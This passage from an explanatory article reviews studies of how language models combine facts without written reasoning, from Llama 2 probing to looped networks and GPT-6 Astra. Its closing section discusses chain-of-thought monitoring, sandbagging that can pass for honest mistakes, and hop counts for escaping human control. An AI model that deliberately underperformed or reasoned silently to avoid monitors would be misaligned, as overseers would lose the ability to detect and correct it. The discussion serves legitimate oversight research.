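Guo and colleagues found signs of the same guessing in Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They gave it chains of facts in ordinary sentences with invented names, for example linking a species to its genus and the genus to its family. The model did well with one chain, but adding a single distractor chain halved the probability it gave to the right answer. They then trained it further on 1,000 prompts, each with one distractor chain. Afterwards it usually chose correctly even with four distractor chains. This suggests that it had learned to follow the chain, but the evidence comes from its answers, not from a layer-by-layer analysis like that of the small network.

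Newer models do much better with facts in the prompt. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), Greenblatt (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of physics Nobel laureates by year. The tables contained every possible value, so the model couldn't find the answer by elimination. Without writing any steps, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones when the prompt repeated the question and the tables.

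In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on 1,000 questions with chains of up to ten hops. The questions came from N-hop lookup, a task in an earlier set of tests called *Think Fast*. The post doesn't describe the questions, but the task's name suggests that the prompt supplies the facts.

These results don't show that a model could follow ten hops through a novel without writing down the steps. Greenblatt points out that the model can solve the table task by matching exact strings, as in RULER's variable tracking. Exact matching could fail in a novel, which might call Tarn "the old man's pupil" in one chapter and "the engineer" in another.

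### Early evidence on facts learned in training

When the facts come from training, the network has to retrieve each one from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Two studies from 2024 looked for signs that models retrieve the facts one after another.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of Llama 2 in two stages, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother is Lula.

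For the first hop, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether the hidden state at the end of the song's title moved towards the name "Stevie". At the best layer, it did so in 71 percent of cases for the smallest model and 78 percent for the largest, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the second hop, they changed the hidden state directly to strengthen the trace of Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for the simpler prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 61 to 65 percent of cases and didn't become more common in larger models.

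In the smallest model, both signs appeared together in up to 46 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. The rate varied widely by kind of question. For 12 of the 52 kinds, the largest model showed both signs more than 64 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues counted only whether a change went in the expected direction, so even a tiny effect was a success, and they didn't require the model to answer correctly. Their results are evidence that a two-step route exists, but not that models usually use it to answer.

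In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked at where in the network each step takes place. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the first step is to identify John Lennon and the second is to identify his spouse, Yoko Ono. They excluded a prompt like this if a model could still complete it with either the song's title or the word "performer" removed, because the model might have been using a shortcut.

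To read a hidden state, the researchers inserted it into a separate prompt that made the model describe what the state represented. In the 40-layer version of Llama 2, the state at the word "Imagine" first produced "John Lennon" at layer 8 on average, and the state at the end of the prompt first produced "Yoko Ono" at about layer 17. The researchers also blocked attention between these two positions for seven layers at a time. In most cases, this check or another one showed that the end of the prompt drew on information from the position of "Imagine", mainly in the middle layers.

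Biran and colleagues then studied prompts where the model could produce each fact separately but failed to combine them, as in the compositionality gap. They attribute these failures to the model identifying Lennon too late. The fact about Lennon's wife may be stored in the lower layers, which the computation has already passed by the time the model identifies him.

They tested this by copying a hidden state from a higher layer back into a lower one and rerunning the model from there, so that it could use its lower layers again. This corrected the answers to 32 to 66 percent of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the position. However, they counted a prompt as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some prompts may have been repaired by chance.

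Other results fit the explanation less well. The intermediate answer appeared later on failed prompts than on successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. The correct final answer also appeared in the hidden states of 33 to 65 percent of the failures. In some of those cases, the model may have completed both hops and then failed to output the result. Or the reading method may have completed the second hop itself, because it runs the hidden state through the model again.

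### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Whether a model can combine two learned facts also depends on how it learned them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine two facts without writing down the steps if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt, but not if they had learned the facts from separate documents.

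Two studies from 2026 trained small models from scratch to find out why. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 40,000 facts about 2,000 symbols and trained an eight-layer network on all of them. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop combinations drawn from 38,000 of the facts. The network saw the other 2,000 facts only singly. The table shows how well this network and a modified one, described below, answered new two-hop questions.

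| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | 100% | 100% |
| Seen only singly | Used in combinations | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Used in combinations | Seen only singly | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network could use a fact it had seen only on its own as the first step of a two-hop question, but not as the second. For example, if the fact is "Tarn trained under Orsk", the name Tarn always enters at the bottom of the network during training, and the lower layers learn to find Orsk. The upper layers only have to turn that result into output. When a question asks whom the bridge's designer trained under, the network doesn't identify the designer as Tarn until about layer 5, and the layers above that have never learned whom Tarn trained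 under.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the network's final hidden state from its state at layer 5 with a simple linear formula. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts, which suggests that the upper layers did little more than translate the layer 5 state into the final one. It worked much less well for two-hop questions, where those layers still had to do a look-up.

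They then made the bottom four layers and the top four share the same parameters. The hidden states therefore pass through the same four layers twice, and any fact stored in those layers is available for both hops. The looped network scored 97 percent on questions that ended with a fact it had seen only on its own, and 84 percent when both facts were of this kind. In natural sentences built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the corresponding scores were 74 to 79 percent and 62 to 66 percent. This resembles the repair by Biran and colleagues, except that the second pass is built into the network.

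*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports a similar failure in ordinary language. Its training data described 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy and six details such as a birthday and an employer. Some of these people also appeared in two-hop statements, while the rest appeared only in single facts. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group, so nobody in the second group was ever an intermediate answer in those statements.

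The experiment compared nine ways of writing the additional training text. When statements left the friend unnamed, as a two-hop question does, models that were further trained on questions about some of the first group answered 54 to 78 percent of two-hop questions about the others in that group. When the two-hop statements always named the friend, accuracy was 2 percent. For the second group, accuracy was at most 2 percent with all nine ways of writing the text.

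Missing knowledge can't explain this, because models failed even when they knew nearly all the single facts about the second group. No model got more than about 2 percent of three-hop questions right, even for people in the two-hop statements.

The study concludes that this kind of exposure in training is "a necessary condition" for combining facts internally. That holds for the designs it tested, but the looped network did well on facts it had never seen in any combination. These models are also very small, with at most 774 million parameters. Commercial models train on vast amounts of text, in which a well-known fact has probably appeared as part of many longer statements.

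### How far current models get from memory

Greenblatt measured how well commercial models combine facts they already know, using questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately. Most of the steps produce or use a number. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
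| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question. It contains no information, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers.

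The difficulty lies in joining recalled facts, since Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent of the single steps right and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, it did worse on the full questions than the older Opus 4. But it had a perfect score on three-hop questions when the tables were in the prompt, so the low scores on recalled facts don't reliably predict how a model will do when the facts are in a document.

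The result for Gemini is somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt discouraged reasoning by giving the model 20 worked examples and the beginning of a reply, and counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning may still have gone unreported, but Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10 percent.

Models' success also depends on the kind of intermediate answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80 percent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5 percent of the time when it was a year. Greenblatt's questions may therefore be harder than average, since their intermediate answers are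 mostly numbers.

In September 2026, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten questions. Four of them form a series with the same final steps. Each describes a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The four questions describe the city differently and need three to six hops, counting the inventor, the letters and the element as one hop each.

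| How the question describes the city | Hops | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| Farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

This design isolates chain length better than most, because the last three steps and the answer never change. But each row is one question asked many times, so the percentages measure how consistently a model answers that question, not how well it answers four-hop questions in general. The difference between 70 and 62 percent could easily be noise. A model might also pick Belgrade without considering the river, since few capitals have an airport named after an inventor. Subramani acknowledges that Astra may not have taken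 every step, and estimates its limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

Gemini's three hops in January and Astra's ten in September can't be compared directly, because Astra's score probably comes from facts in the prompt, while Gemini had to recall its facts. Subramani's questions also require recall, but they are few, differ from Greenblatt's and were asked without filler or worked examples. Comparisons within each test are safer. On Greenblatt's questions, Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-4, and on all 24 of Subramani's, Astra did at least as well as Sol. Models are clearly getting better at connecting facts without writing down the steps, but no common test shows by how many hops.

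Subramani suspects that Astra has a looped design, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts from its lower layers. The results of Zhang and colleagues make this plausible but don't show that Astra works this way. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats the looped design as a rumour and questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than looping, but finds this explanation inadequate because some specific mechanism must allow the extra steps.

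### What supervisors can no longer read

Some developers supervise their models by having people or other models read the chain of thought for signs of misconduct. This works best if a model has to write down its reasoning to do anything complicated. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the revised version of the paper by Balesni and colleagues, argues that combining two facts is so basic that if models couldn't do it silently, they would probably have to write out their reasoning for many complex tasks too. Models can now do it silently, so there is less reason to expect that they have to write out their reasoning for those tasks.

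OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports that with written reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number as the answer. In such cases a monitor can see only the model's actions. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers this setting, but even with reasoning on, Astra's chains of thought were shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Much of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more.

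Actions alone can reveal some kinds of misconduct, and monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Such monitors are less useful against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because sandbagging can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. The danger may therefore be largely limited to tasks that Astra can complete without written reasoning, so it is important to know how much a model can do without writing down the steps.

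Multi-hop questions give only a rough idea of whether a model could plan something harmful without writing down its reasoning. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging takes up to three hops and that escaping human control would take many, but nobody has measured either. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that the facts a model would need for sabotage are much more closely associated than an element and the age at which Tesla died, so they may be easier to combine. The same uncertainty affects anyone checking answers about a document. If Astra's written reasoning goes straight from the Corran Bridge to 1871, it may still have made the hops through the names it left out.
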